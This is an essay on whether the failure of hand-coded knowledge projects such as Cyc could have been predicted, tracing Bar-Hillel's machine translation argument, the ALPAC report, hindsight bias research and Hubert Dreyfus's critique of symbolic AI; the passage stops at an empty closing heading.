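# Could the failure of hand-coded knowledge as a route to general AI have been predicted?

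## Hand-coded knowledge and what counts as foreseeing its failure

In knowledge engineering, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) system by writing down what it should know as explicit rules and facts. From the 1950s to the 2000s, many researchers hoped it would lead to general AI, a system that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can (definitions differ). Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was the largest attempt. Neither Cyc nor any similar project produced general intelligence, and the systems that have come closest to it learned from data instead. Whether anyone could have foreseen this depends partly on what "failed" means and partly on which early warnings deserve credit.

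The name is older than Cyc. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) recalled describing DENDRAL, a chemistry program, to fellow researcher Donald Michie in 1968. Michie called the work "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum found the phrase clever but unpronounceable, so he shortened it.

### A program made of rules

A program of this type has two parts. The knowledge base stores the facts and rules, and the inference engine draws conclusions from them. Suppose a toy program for diagnosing rashes holds three facts about the case in front of it:

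- The patient is ten years old.
- The patient has reddish spots on the body.
- The patient has never had a measles vaccination.

It also holds two rules:

- Rule 1: IF the patient is under fifteen and has reddish spots on the body, THEN the patient has a childhood rash.
- Rule 2: IF the patient has a childhood rash and has never had a measles vaccination, THEN the patient has measles.

The engine searches for a rule whose conditions all match stored facts. Rule 2 does not match at first, because no stored fact is about a childhood rash. Rule 1 does, so the engine adds its conclusion to the knowledge base as a fourth fact. On the next pass Rule 2 matches, and the engine derives that the patient has measles.

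If the patient is a ten-year-old car with rust, all three facts are true of it, both rules match, and the engine again derives measles. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) uses the car to show how ridiculous such programs' mistakes can look. A programmer can fix this mistake by adding that only living things get diseases and that cars are not alive, but the program then needs another rule for a child with spots of face paint.

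Researchers call this brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail badly on cases slightly outside those its builders foresaw. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI, complaining that such programs also "usually do not recognize their own limitations". People run out of expertise too, but they can fall back on common sense, the knowledge that nearly everyone has and that texts leave unsaid.

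Within their limits the programs could be very good. Feigenbaum's example was PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests using 55 rules that engineers had obtained from a lung specialist. On 150 cases not used to write the rules, its diagnoses agreed with the specialist's about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the engineers required. The work took under 50 hours with the specialist and under ten person-weeks of engineering. It went so fast partly because the engineers reused the inference engine from MYCIN, an earlier medical program, and replaced its rules about infectious diseases with the lung rules. Feigenbaum thought this fitted a decade's experience that a program's power came mainly from its knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference.

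### Reasoning in symbols and writing by hand

The toy program is also an example of symbolic AI, which reasons by manipulating explicit, language-like or logical expressions. Symbolic AI is distinct from knowledge engineering, though the two are easy to confuse because for decades the same people did both. The theory behind symbolic AI, which Lenat and Feigenbaum credited to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, holds only that a computer can act intelligently by representing the world as structures of symbols and operating on them. It doesn't specify who or what supplies the structures.

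A program can supply many of them. Gunning's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), written for the US defense research agency DARPA, described a system called NELL that had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010. Its builders gave it hundreds of categories and relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. From these and some human feedback, it had collected 120 million beliefs such as "the Maple Leafs won the Stanley Cup", each with a confidence level. NELL's knowledge is symbolic, but people typed in very little of it.

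If hand-coding failed because there was too much knowledge to enter by hand, symbolic AI might survive the failure. But Gunning thought Cyc's black-or-white concepts never quite matched the human concepts they stood for, which would be a problem however the concepts got into the machine. He judged that NELL had also fallen short of useful common sense, but blamed its shallow and ambiguous representations. A critic who said the knowledge could never all be typed in was therefore making a different prediction from one who said logic was the wrong medium, even if both expected Cyc to disappoint.

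### The hypothesis, and three meanings of "failed"

The hypothesis is that enough hand-entered knowledge yields general intelligence, and Lenat and Feigenbaum based it on several claims. Their Knowledge Principle was that a system performs a task very well primarily because it has specific knowledge of that task. They had real evidence for this. On one typical problem, adding successive kinds of chemical knowledge to the program DENDRAL cut the number of candidate structures for a molecule from about 43 million to one. Their Breadth Hypothesis was that coping with the unexpected takes very general knowledge, plus knowledge of distant fields from which to draw analogies. They admitted that they had less evidence for this.

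The boldest claim, called "Knowledge is All There Is", was that intelligence needs no sophisticated, still-undiscovered way of controlling reasoning, because strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge that people can write down like any other. Its proponents expected that people would have to enter knowledge by hand only until the knowledge base was large enough for the machine to learn faster by reading, and eventually by making its own discoveries.

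Such a hypothesis can fail by missing its dates. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the hand-coding and reading phases might take about a decade each and end in a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. That would have meant a finished system by roughly 2007, and none appeared. But lateness is weak evidence against an idea, since many ideas that eventually worked were late.

Hand-coding might also have been sound in principle and still have lost to a quicker or cheaper approach. Predicting that kind of failure required judging the rival's prospects as well as Cyc's.

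In its strongest sense, the claim that the failure was foreseeable means that the approach could never have worked, whatever the time and money. Brachman and Levesque (2021) came close to saying this in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*. They defined common sense as an ability to use everyday knowledge effectively in pursuit of practical goals, and argued that no quantity of stored facts amounts to that ability. In their view, a system like Cyc was a "fancy calculator", because the user picks the question, presses the button and decides what the answer is good for. They thought it lacked an overall design for applying the right knowledge at the right moment and abandoning unproductive lines of thought. This directly contradicts Lenat and Feigenbaum's "Knowledge is All There Is". Lenat and Feigenbaum could have answered that knowing when to give up is one more thing to write down. The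 historical record cannot settle the dispute, because it can show that a project ran late or that a rival passed it, but showing that the project was impossible requires an argument.

### Hindsight bias

Anyone who looks back at these projects already knows how they turned out, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) reports the classic experiments on this tendency, which is called hindsight bias.

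In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal and listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group learned nothing more. Each of the other four groups read a final sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had really happened, so three of the four were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

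Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, which gave 24 such comparisons. In every one, people who were told an outcome, even a false one, thought it more likely than people who were not told, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

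The report also changed which details seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for students who knew no outcome and 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won. A historian of AI may similarly give too much weight to old criticisms that fit the outcome and overlook the rest.

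Fischhoff then asked new groups of students to set the outcome aside. In the second experiment, students were asked to answer as if they had not known the outcome, but they still rated it 9.2 points more likely. In the third, they guessed how other students who had not known the outcome would answer, and the increase was 8.7 points. The third task closely resembles asking what an observer in 1984 should have thought of Cyc.

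The size of the effect is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study, one successful and two failed. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; the pooled effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, has such a similar title and result that it may come from the same project.

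A very large literature weighs against this. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also called *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers that featured the bias, and Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites findings of it in many real-world settings. So the bias probably exists and varies a good deal in strength. The retrospective also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it. Fixed tests are therefore a better safeguard for a historian than good intentions.

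### Four tests of foresight

A prediction should be recorded in a document dated before the outcome, because memory is unreliable. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were. When asked later to recall their estimates, people overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A critic who remembers having doubted Cyc all along could be making the same error. Long projects complicate this test because they seldom fail on a particular day, and a warning issued in year fifteen may do little more than describe the first fourteen years.

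A prediction should also specify the approach, what that approach will not achieve and, preferably, by when. Almost nothing that happens could disprove "Machines will never really think," for example.

A prediction should count as foresight only if it gave the right reason for the failure, since people can be right by accident. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected a shortage of computing time to limit Eurisko, an earlier program of Lenat's that learned by discovery. By their account, its lack of knowledge about the world limited it instead. Anyone who had predicted that slow hardware would stall Eurisko would have been right about the stall but wrong about its cause. Applying this test to hand-coded knowledge requires some agreement on why it failed, and Gunning's explanation differs from Brachman and Levesque's.

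Finally, the prediction should be discriminating, meaning that its author would not have said the same of an approach that later succeeded. Skeptics fail this test more easily than the others. Brachman and Levesque made much the same complaint about systems trained on large amounts of data, including the language model GPT, and systems of that family are now the nearest thing to general AI. Lenat and Feigenbaum were skeptical of neural networks, and listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among their colleagues' idle wishes.

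### Base rates and Bayes' rule

An observer with no opinion about logic or typing speeds could still have formed an expectation by asking how such projects usually end. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, before anyone considers what is particular to the current case. Fischhoff imagined a judge who knows of four earlier wars indistinguishable from the one in Nepal. The Gurkhas won two of them, so the base rate of a Gurkha victory is 50 percent. If the Gurkhas win a fifth such war, the judge can raise the rate to 60 percent without bias.

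Historical cases are rarely indistinguishable. Cyc was an AI project, a very large software project and a scientific bet on a single idea, and each description puts it in a different reference class with its own rate of failure.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a base rate with further evidence. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

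posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If one mushroom in ten in a wood is poisonous, the prior odds that a mushroom is poisonous are 1 to 9. If a brown ring is six times as common on poisonous mushrooms as on safe ones, a mushroom with a ring has odds of 6 to 9, or a 40 percent chance, of being poisonous.

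Fischhoff calculated that hearing the outcome affected his students' judgments as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 would have, although he had asked them to judge only from the passage.

The likelihood ratio for a critic's warning is the probability that the critic would predict failure if the approach was going to fail, divided by the probability that the critic would predict failure if it was going to succeed. A critic who predicts failure for everything has a ratio of 1, so the warning doesn't change the odds given by the base rate. If a critic was three times as likely to predict failure for an approach that would fail as for one that would succeed, the warning triples the odds of failure. A warning from a second critic with the same ratio triples them again only if the two judged independently, which isn't the case if the second took the argument from the first critic's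 book.

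## Machine translation and Bar-Hillel's 1960 argument

Machine translation was one of the first large projects to face the problem of common-sense knowledge. In the 1950s, researchers wrote dictionaries and grammar rules, and many of them expected good automatic translation within a few years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, argued in 1960 that this would not happen, because a translator has to know about the world as well as about two languages.

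### The optimism of the 1950s

Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 1951. He organized the field's first conference a year later, when he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on machine translation full-time by the end of 1958, at a cost of about three million dollars a year.

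A demonstration in New York in January 1954 had attracted much of this interest. IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). In a press release, IBM (1954) quoted the Georgetown linguist Leon Dostert, who thought that electronic translation might be a reality in important fields "five, perhaps three years hence".

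Similar forecasts were still common when Bar-Hillel wrote his survey. Erwin Reifler in Seattle believed that researchers would soon solve the remaining linguistic problems for several important languages. At Georgetown, Ariadne Lukjanow's group claimed high-quality, fully automatic translation of Russian chemistry papers, using a scheme that sorted Russian words into some 300 classes of meaning. The group had not published its program. Bar-Hillel replied that, once it did, anyone who took the trouble could find within a week a chemistry sentence that the program could not translate properly.

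### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel was attacking one particular goal, fully automatic high-quality translation. "Fully automatic" meant that nobody edits the result, and "high-quality" meant as good as the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. He thought a machine working with a human editor was a sensible aim.

Bar-Hillel based his argument on a short story in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), an appendix to the survey. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and then John is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" meant only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader of English chooses the enclosure, but he claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same.

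Grammar does not help, because "pen" is a noun in both senses and the sentence has the same structure either way. A dictionary only lists the two senses. The usual suggestion was to use the neighboring words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had argued that a word's meaning becomes unambiguous if one can see enough of the text on either side. Bar-Hillel accepted this for intelligent readers, since authors write for them, but not for machines. Suppose a program translates "pen" as the French *plume*, the writing tool, whenever "inkstand" is nearby. It will translate "pen" correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" but incorrectly in "The inkstand was in the pen", although both sentences contain the same words.

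Bar-Hillel thought readers choose the right meaning of "pen" because they know the relative sizes of writing pens, toy boxes and playpens. Macklovitch (1995) added that they must also be able to reason about those sizes.

When Bar-Hillel presented this argument, colleagues asked why someone could not give the machine the missing knowledge. A special rule for boxes and pens would not help with the next example, so he took them to mean that the machine needed a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. He called this "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them.

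One stored fact and some arithmetic yield all the other facts about the chairs, so the example does not show that an encyclopedia is impossible. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might make the same inferences, but he objected that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it draw them in the situations where a person would. That was a reasonable description of 1960, but it did not rule out finding a way later, as Cyc would attempt to do. Bar-Hillel described his argument as almost a full demonstration that the goal was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". It showed only that good translation requires knowledge of the world and that the programs of the day had none.

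Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and thought some scientific articles might contain none. But if they occurred at all, a service promising human-quality translation would need a human editor. He also warned against judging the remaining work by the progress so far. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that reduced them to eighty would seem nearly finished, but choosing among those eighty would take many times the effort already spent.

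### His view of statistics and learning

The methods that eventually worked were statistical. They used large amounts of text to estimate which translation was most probable. In section 1.5 of his survey, Bar-Hillel argued that translation researchers overestimated statistics. He considered this a remnant of the early 1950s, when many people expected the statistical theory of communication to solve most problems of communication, and he thought researchers had wasted much time gathering figures of no clear use.

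In the same section he criticized the "empirical approach" of a RAND Corporation group that distrusted grammar books and worked out rules afresh from a large collection of texts. Bar-Hillel found this wasteful, since grammarians had already drawn on far more text than the group could. But at RAND people analyzed the texts and wrote the rules, so his criticism did not cover programs that learn for themselves.

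His advice in the preceding section comes closer to rejecting the later methods. He wrote that designers should never let a machine choose a translation on frequency alone, even if the frequencies were reliable. The resulting text would read smoothly, which would make its occasional errors hard to notice, and people who use today's fluent systems face the same danger.

Bar-Hillel changed his mind about learning machines. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he had written that accurate automatic translation would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved by learning, or some combination of the two. In the 1960 survey, he still thought that a machine unable to learn would never consistently translate well, which left some hope for machines that could learn.

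Two years later Bar-Hillel gave up that hope in "Why Machines Won't Learn to Translate Well", the last of his *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (1962). A good translator, he said, needs a command of both languages, general background knowledge, expertise in the subject and intelligence, and existing learning programs offered no way to acquire these. The best-known one played checkers. Its programmer had given it the legal moves and a set of strategies, and training only changed how it ranked the strategies. Some researchers hoped that computers would discover the rules of grammar by induction from large texts. Bar-Hillel called such talk irresponsible and described "induction" as a "magic word". Children master grammar after hearing a few hundred thousand utterances, but he attributed this to an inborn faculty of language that nobody knew how to program.

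Other specialists were beginning to share Bar-Hillel's view of full automation. Oettinger (1963), in *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation*, agreed with the main outlines of his critique and called the outlook "grim". Oettinger's group at Harvard had built a program that listed every structure its grammar allowed for a sentence, and it had found far more ambiguity than anyone expected. In one test sentence, about people who apply for marriage licenses wearing shorts, "wearing shorts" could grammatically describe the licenses. Oettinger disagreed with Bar-Hillel on one point. Bar-Hillel feared that grammars of this type would need an unmanageable number of rules, but the Harvard grammar had shrunk from 3,500 rules to 2,100 while becoming somewhat more powerful.

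### The ALPAC review

Oettinger then served on the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1964 to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on the field and closely related subjects over ten years.

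The committee relied on tests and prices more than on philosophy. In one study, people reading Russian physics documents in English were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower with unedited machine translations than with human ones, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Human editing improved the machine translations but removed the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for translation by outside translators. Translators were not scarce either. About 500 were registered for work in Washington, where the employment service had no requests for a full-time translator.

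The committee also printed samples of machine output on space biology. One system produced "cages of different fabrics" where the Russian meant cells of different tissues. This is the same general type of error as confusing two kinds of pen, though a biology glossary would have prevented it. Guinea pigs became "maritime piglets", many words stayed in Russian, and the committee thought that unnatural phrasing and word order caused much of the difficulty for readers. These systems were already failing on sentences less subtle than Bar-Hillel's. Still, Victor Yngve, Bar-Hillel's successor at MIT, told the committee that he expected full automation some day but that essential knowledge was missing. He had already written that the work had met a "semantic barrier".

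The ALPAC report helped end substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996). Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962, and Georgetown had received no money since 1963. The University of Texas project continued until 1975. Hutchins also thought that real spending had been closer to $12 or $13 million, because the committee's total included computer equipment and other work. Research continued in Canada, France and Germany (Hutchins 2014).

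ALPAC considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian. It recommended further support for computer research on language and did not say that machine translation was impossible. The lack of American progress after 1966 is hard to interpret because it partly reflects ALPAC's effect on budgets, which left few people paid to work on machine translation.

### How machines learned to translate

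Rule-based translation revived in the 1980s, and systems based on collections of text followed, as Hutchins describes in *Machine Translation*. Around 1990 researchers at IBM trained a statistical system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate an English sentence *s*, a system of this type looks for the French sentence *t* with the highest value of

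P(*t*) × P(*s* | *t*)

The program estimates P(*t*), the probability of the French sentence *t*, from French text. It estimates P(*s* | *t*), the probability of the English sentence *s* given *t*, from pairs of translated sentences. Nobody has to write a rule about pens. But the early systems estimated P(*t*) from runs of only a few words, so they could choose the right sense of "pen" only if the counts for nearby words happened to favor it.

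In 1995 Lenat used Bar-Hillel's example to explain the need for Cyc. He asked how a program could tell which "pen" is meant in "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box". He answered that statistics and word frequencies "do not resolve such questions", but that a program with a few facts about boxes and pens could resolve them easily. He also gave the example of Huck resting his bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock". The writer obviously meant "dock", but a program that counted which words occur together would miss the error, because "sock" often occurs with "toes".

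Lenat and Bar-Hillel agreed that language requires knowledge of the world, and neither expected statistics to supply it. But Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless for people to try to write that knowledge down, while Lenat thought about a million hand-written statements would be enough for machines to begin learning the rest.

Both underestimated how far statistical methods could develop. Neural translation systems, which spread in the 2010s, represent each word according to the other words in the sentence and their order, so they can treat "the pen in the inkstand" differently from "the inkstand in the pen". Claims of success came early. Google titled its account of its system "Bridging the gap between human and machine translation", and by 2018 other researchers were disputing claims that machines translated as well as people, in work cited by *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Common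 sense also remained a concern. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) cites a paper that tests it in neural systems and has a title beginning "The box is in the pen".

Large language models then extended the training from translated sentences to enormous amounts of general text. Learning which things fit inside which helps a model predict the next word in stories about children, toys and furniture. The models absorbed much of Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia in this way, without anyone compiling it. They also learned from vastly more language than any child hears, so they did not need a copy of the inborn faculty he considered essential. A current model can translate his own example, but this is weak evidence because the sentence is famous and the model's training data probably includes discussions of it, so performance on new texts is more informative.

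The main public comparison is the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The titles of its reports, listed in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), give a rough chronology. Large language models were "not quite there yet" in 2023, translation was "not solved yet" in 2024, and in 2025 it was "time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". According to *North Small Translate* (2026), the best systems have now mostly "solved" a test of translation from English into 55 languages and dialects, though the 2026 contest is much harder.

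*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automated judge's ranking of the 2026 entries alongside human translators. People editing machine output came first, with an average rank of 1.3, and strong general-purpose models were near the top. People translating from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table. The judge was itself a language model and may have favored translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as edited machine output tends to. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that human judges marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems in the 2026 contest and graded 49.1 percent of them as major, but that total combines weak systems with strong ones.

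Bar-Hillel's standard was the quality of an average qualified translator, and the best systems now reach it on many texts without an editor. He was wrong to forecast that this would never happen, although the combination of machine and editor that he recommended still came first in the automated ranking.

### A verdict on the forecast

Bar-Hillel's prediction was on record well before the outcome. By 1960 he had some failure to look back on, because Dostert's deadline had passed. But in 1953, before the New York demonstration, he had already ruled out accurate automatic translation for the near future.

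The prediction was also specific about the goal and the standard of quality, and it held for several decades. Its time limit was less clear, because Bar-Hillel sometimes ruled out success only for the foreseeable future and sometimes forever. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, published in *The Times Literary Supplement*, Bar-Hillel (1962) chose "never", even for scientific texts.

Bar-Hillel largely gave the right reason. Good translation did need knowledge of the world, and no team ever managed to write enough of it down. But he asserted more than he proved that no team could, and the systems ALPAC examined also had simpler faults.

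Bar-Hillel's pessimism gave no guidance on whether to prefer hand-coded knowledge or learning from large texts, because he expected both to fail. He dismissed learning from large texts, the approach that later worked, at least as firmly as he dismissed the encyclopedia. He did limit one of his 1962 conclusions to learning machines as people then knew them or could foresee them from known principles, and modern neural networks go far beyond the devices he had in mind. But in the same year he called complete automation "wholly utopian" without any such limit.

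Bar-Hillel's argument about the encyclopedia was still useful to anyone assessing Cyc in 1984, because he had identified the knowledge a machine would need and given a reason to doubt that people could supply it by hand. His own 1953 remark about trillions of bits and programs that learn was the best hint of what might work instead, and large language models have both.

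## Hubert Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI

Bar-Hillel limited his argument to translation. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, extended it to almost everything intelligent people do, in a paper that the RAND Corporation released in December 1965. He revised his case for more than thirty years, and in 1992 he used it to criticize Cyc. The first version partly responded to very confident promises.

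### What the field had promised

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955), written for a 1956 workshop, opened with the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Knowledge engineering depends on something like this being true, because people can write down only what they can describe.

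The plan was for ten people to spend two months on language, abstraction, problem solving and self-improvement, and to make "a significant advance" on at least one of them. This goal was more modest than the plan's reputation suggests. By 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made an advance in problem solving with a program that proved theorems in logic, though it was a separate project. It took more than sixty years for programs to use language well.

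Simon was bolder. In a November 1957 talk, he announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and he made four predictions for the next ten years. He made a broader prediction in 1965, and Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, made his own in 1967.

| Prediction | Made by | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Simon, 1957 | 1967 | Thirty years late: a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
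| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Simon, 1957 | 1967 | About thirty years late: in 1996 a program solved the Robbins problem, open since the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics value highly | Simon, 1957 | 1967 | Missed |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | Simon, 1957 | 1967 | Missed, and still untrue |
| Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | Simon, 1965 | 1985 | Missed |
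| The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" | Missed |

Minsky had once hoped that common sense was mainly a matter of cataloging enough facts, but by 1982 he was telling a reporter that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". Dreyfus gave different figures over the years for how many facts Minsky had thought were needed. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, gives a few hundred thousand. Dreyfus put the figure at ten million in 1992, and notes of a 1998 talk, *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus*, put it at about 100,000. Secondhand reports of old forecasts need some caution, even when they come from people who were there.

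### The 1965 paper

RAND hired Hubert Dreyfus through Stuart Dreyfus, who worked there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's research (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported that researchers in game playing, problem solving and translation had all had dramatic early success with simple tasks, predicted much more, and then got stuck. Researchers in pattern recognition had got stuck without any easy early success.

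Some of Dreyfus's evidence was very good. He traced a geometry program's proof of an elementary theorem, that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, to Pappus, around 300 AD. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised the program for finding a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years" had missed. Newell and Simon's chess program, on which they had partly based their forecasts, lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. When two other researchers defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal, Dreyfus objected that this definition would let the first man to climb a tree claim progress toward the moon.

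Dreyfus explained the stalled progress by describing three things that people do and programs did not. The first concerns attention. Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves one by one. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than a hundred positions per move, so he can hardly have found the rook by checking every piece. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board, at the edge of the player's awareness, had drawn his attention to it.

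People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Before Newell and Simon wrote a program that planned logic proofs, they sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that the sorting was the part that took insight, and the programmers had done it. In most knowledge engineering, programmers likewise do the part that takes insight.

Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. They can obey the instruction "Stand near me" without an exact definition of "near". It can mean pressed against the speaker when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or a mile away when one physicist says it to another at a bomb test.

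### Which facts matter

Dreyfus's best example of the problem of relevance is a program that bets on horses. He thought that a program given each horse's age, jockey and past results might do better than the average handicapper. But other facts sometimes decide a race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent fight with the owner. The program would never finish if it examined every fact that could possibly matter, so its programmers have to leave most of them out. A person who happens to notice the goldenrod will then sometimes beat it.

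A programmer who added a rule about when to consider allergies would also have to write a rule for when to use that one. A person at the track sees the horse sneezing and thinks of pollen without running through a list.

The example shows why adding facts is not enough, but it doesn't show that computers can't bet well. People overlook the goldenrod too, so a program could occasionally lose to them and still be a good bettor. Dreyfus also assumed that a program can take a fact into account only by examining it explicitly, but a neural network, which learns numerical connection strengths from examples, can use thousands of weak cues at once.

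Dreyfus came close to seeing the importance of learning. He wrote that the only way to make a computer understand language was "to program it to learn about the world". Two pages later he rejected this idea, arguing that learning a language already requires the human abilities he had described. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown", a child who doesn't share some of the teacher's purposes cannot tell whether the word refers to the color, the shape or the table.

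Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel's argument about the pen at length and reused his phrase about the infinity of facts, so an observer in 1984 who had read both should not have counted them as two independent warnings.

### Four assumptions

In 1972 the paper grew into a book. Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed four assumptions to the field:

- **Biological:** the brain works with on-off switches, like a digital computer.
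- **Psychological:** the mind works by applying rules to symbols, like a program.
- **Epistemological:** even if the mind doesn't work that way, formal rules can capture what people know and do.
- **Ontological:** everything an intelligent being needs to know about the world consists of separate, definite facts that keep their meaning in any context.

A knowledge engineer can give up the biological and psychological assumptions, because Cyc didn't have to work like a brain or a mind. But it needed the epistemological and ontological assumptions to hold, at least well enough for practical purposes, and Dreyfus's later work concentrated on these two.

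Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of common sense is skill rather than knowledge of facts. His brother Stuart described how people acquire skills. A beginner at chess follows rules about features such as the value of the pieces. With experience, players begin to recognize whole situations, and a grandmaster often sees the right move immediately. Feigenbaum had maintained that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by a rule must still follow it unconsciously. The brothers compared this to saying that cyclists who learned with training wheels must still have invisible ones.

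Dreyfus's account of what expertise feels like is plausible. But even if people don't use rules, a machine that does might get the same results, so the account could not show that Cyc would fail.

### The argument against Cyc

A television documentary cut interviews with Dreyfus and Lenat together into a sort of debate. Lenat gave Cyc a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus thought he had come across as "dubious but ill-informed", and he used the introduction to the next edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), to make a better case. The book divides the problem of common sense into three parts: organizing everyday knowledge so that a machine can draw inferences from it, expressing skills as facts, and finding the relevant knowledge in a particular situation.

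Presents illustrate the first two. In the 1998 lecture Dreyfus pointed out exceptions to the plausible rule that a child who already has a toy won't want another one like it. The rule is false of marbles, cookies and dollar bills, and these exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a child with too many marbles. It is also unclear where in a knowledge base the rule belongs, since it isn't specifically about birthdays or toys. People who grow up with a custom of giving presents handle all this easily, and can even invent a new kind of present that everyone recognizes as just right. Dreyfus doubted that a program could do the same with any list of facts about presents.

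Dreyfus thought that finding the relevant knowledge was much harder than answering questions from stored data. In each new situation, Cyc would have to classify the situation, search for facts that might matter in situations like it, and then work out which of them did matter. Every fact its staff added would make the search longer, whereas people recall what they need more easily as they learn more about a subject.

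Lenat agreed that searches slow down as a knowledge base grows. He planned to wait until Cyc was finding good analogies slowly, ask what extra knowledge lets people skip most of the search, and enter that as well. Dreyfus objected that rules for finding facts are just more facts and might make matters worse. His objection was hasty, because such rules can save more searching than they add, just as a library catalog adds text but saves far more reading. Experiments would have to show whether Lenat's shortcuts could more than offset the slowdown as the knowledge base grew, and Dreyfus admitted that there was no proof the problems were insoluble.

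When Cyc had about five years of its planned decade left, Dreyfus thought it "highly likely" that the dream of symbolic AI would be over by the end of the century.

In the same introduction, he described his work since 1965 as a "repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that symbolic AI would fail. He had taken the intuition from Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and the later Wittgenstein, who held that people cope with everyday life without a theory of it. His supporting argument moved from context in 1965 to know-how in 1979 and skill in the 1980s. Because he kept finding new reasons for the same conclusion, it is harder to credit him with having the right reason, although he was concerned with relevance throughout.

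### How AI researchers replied

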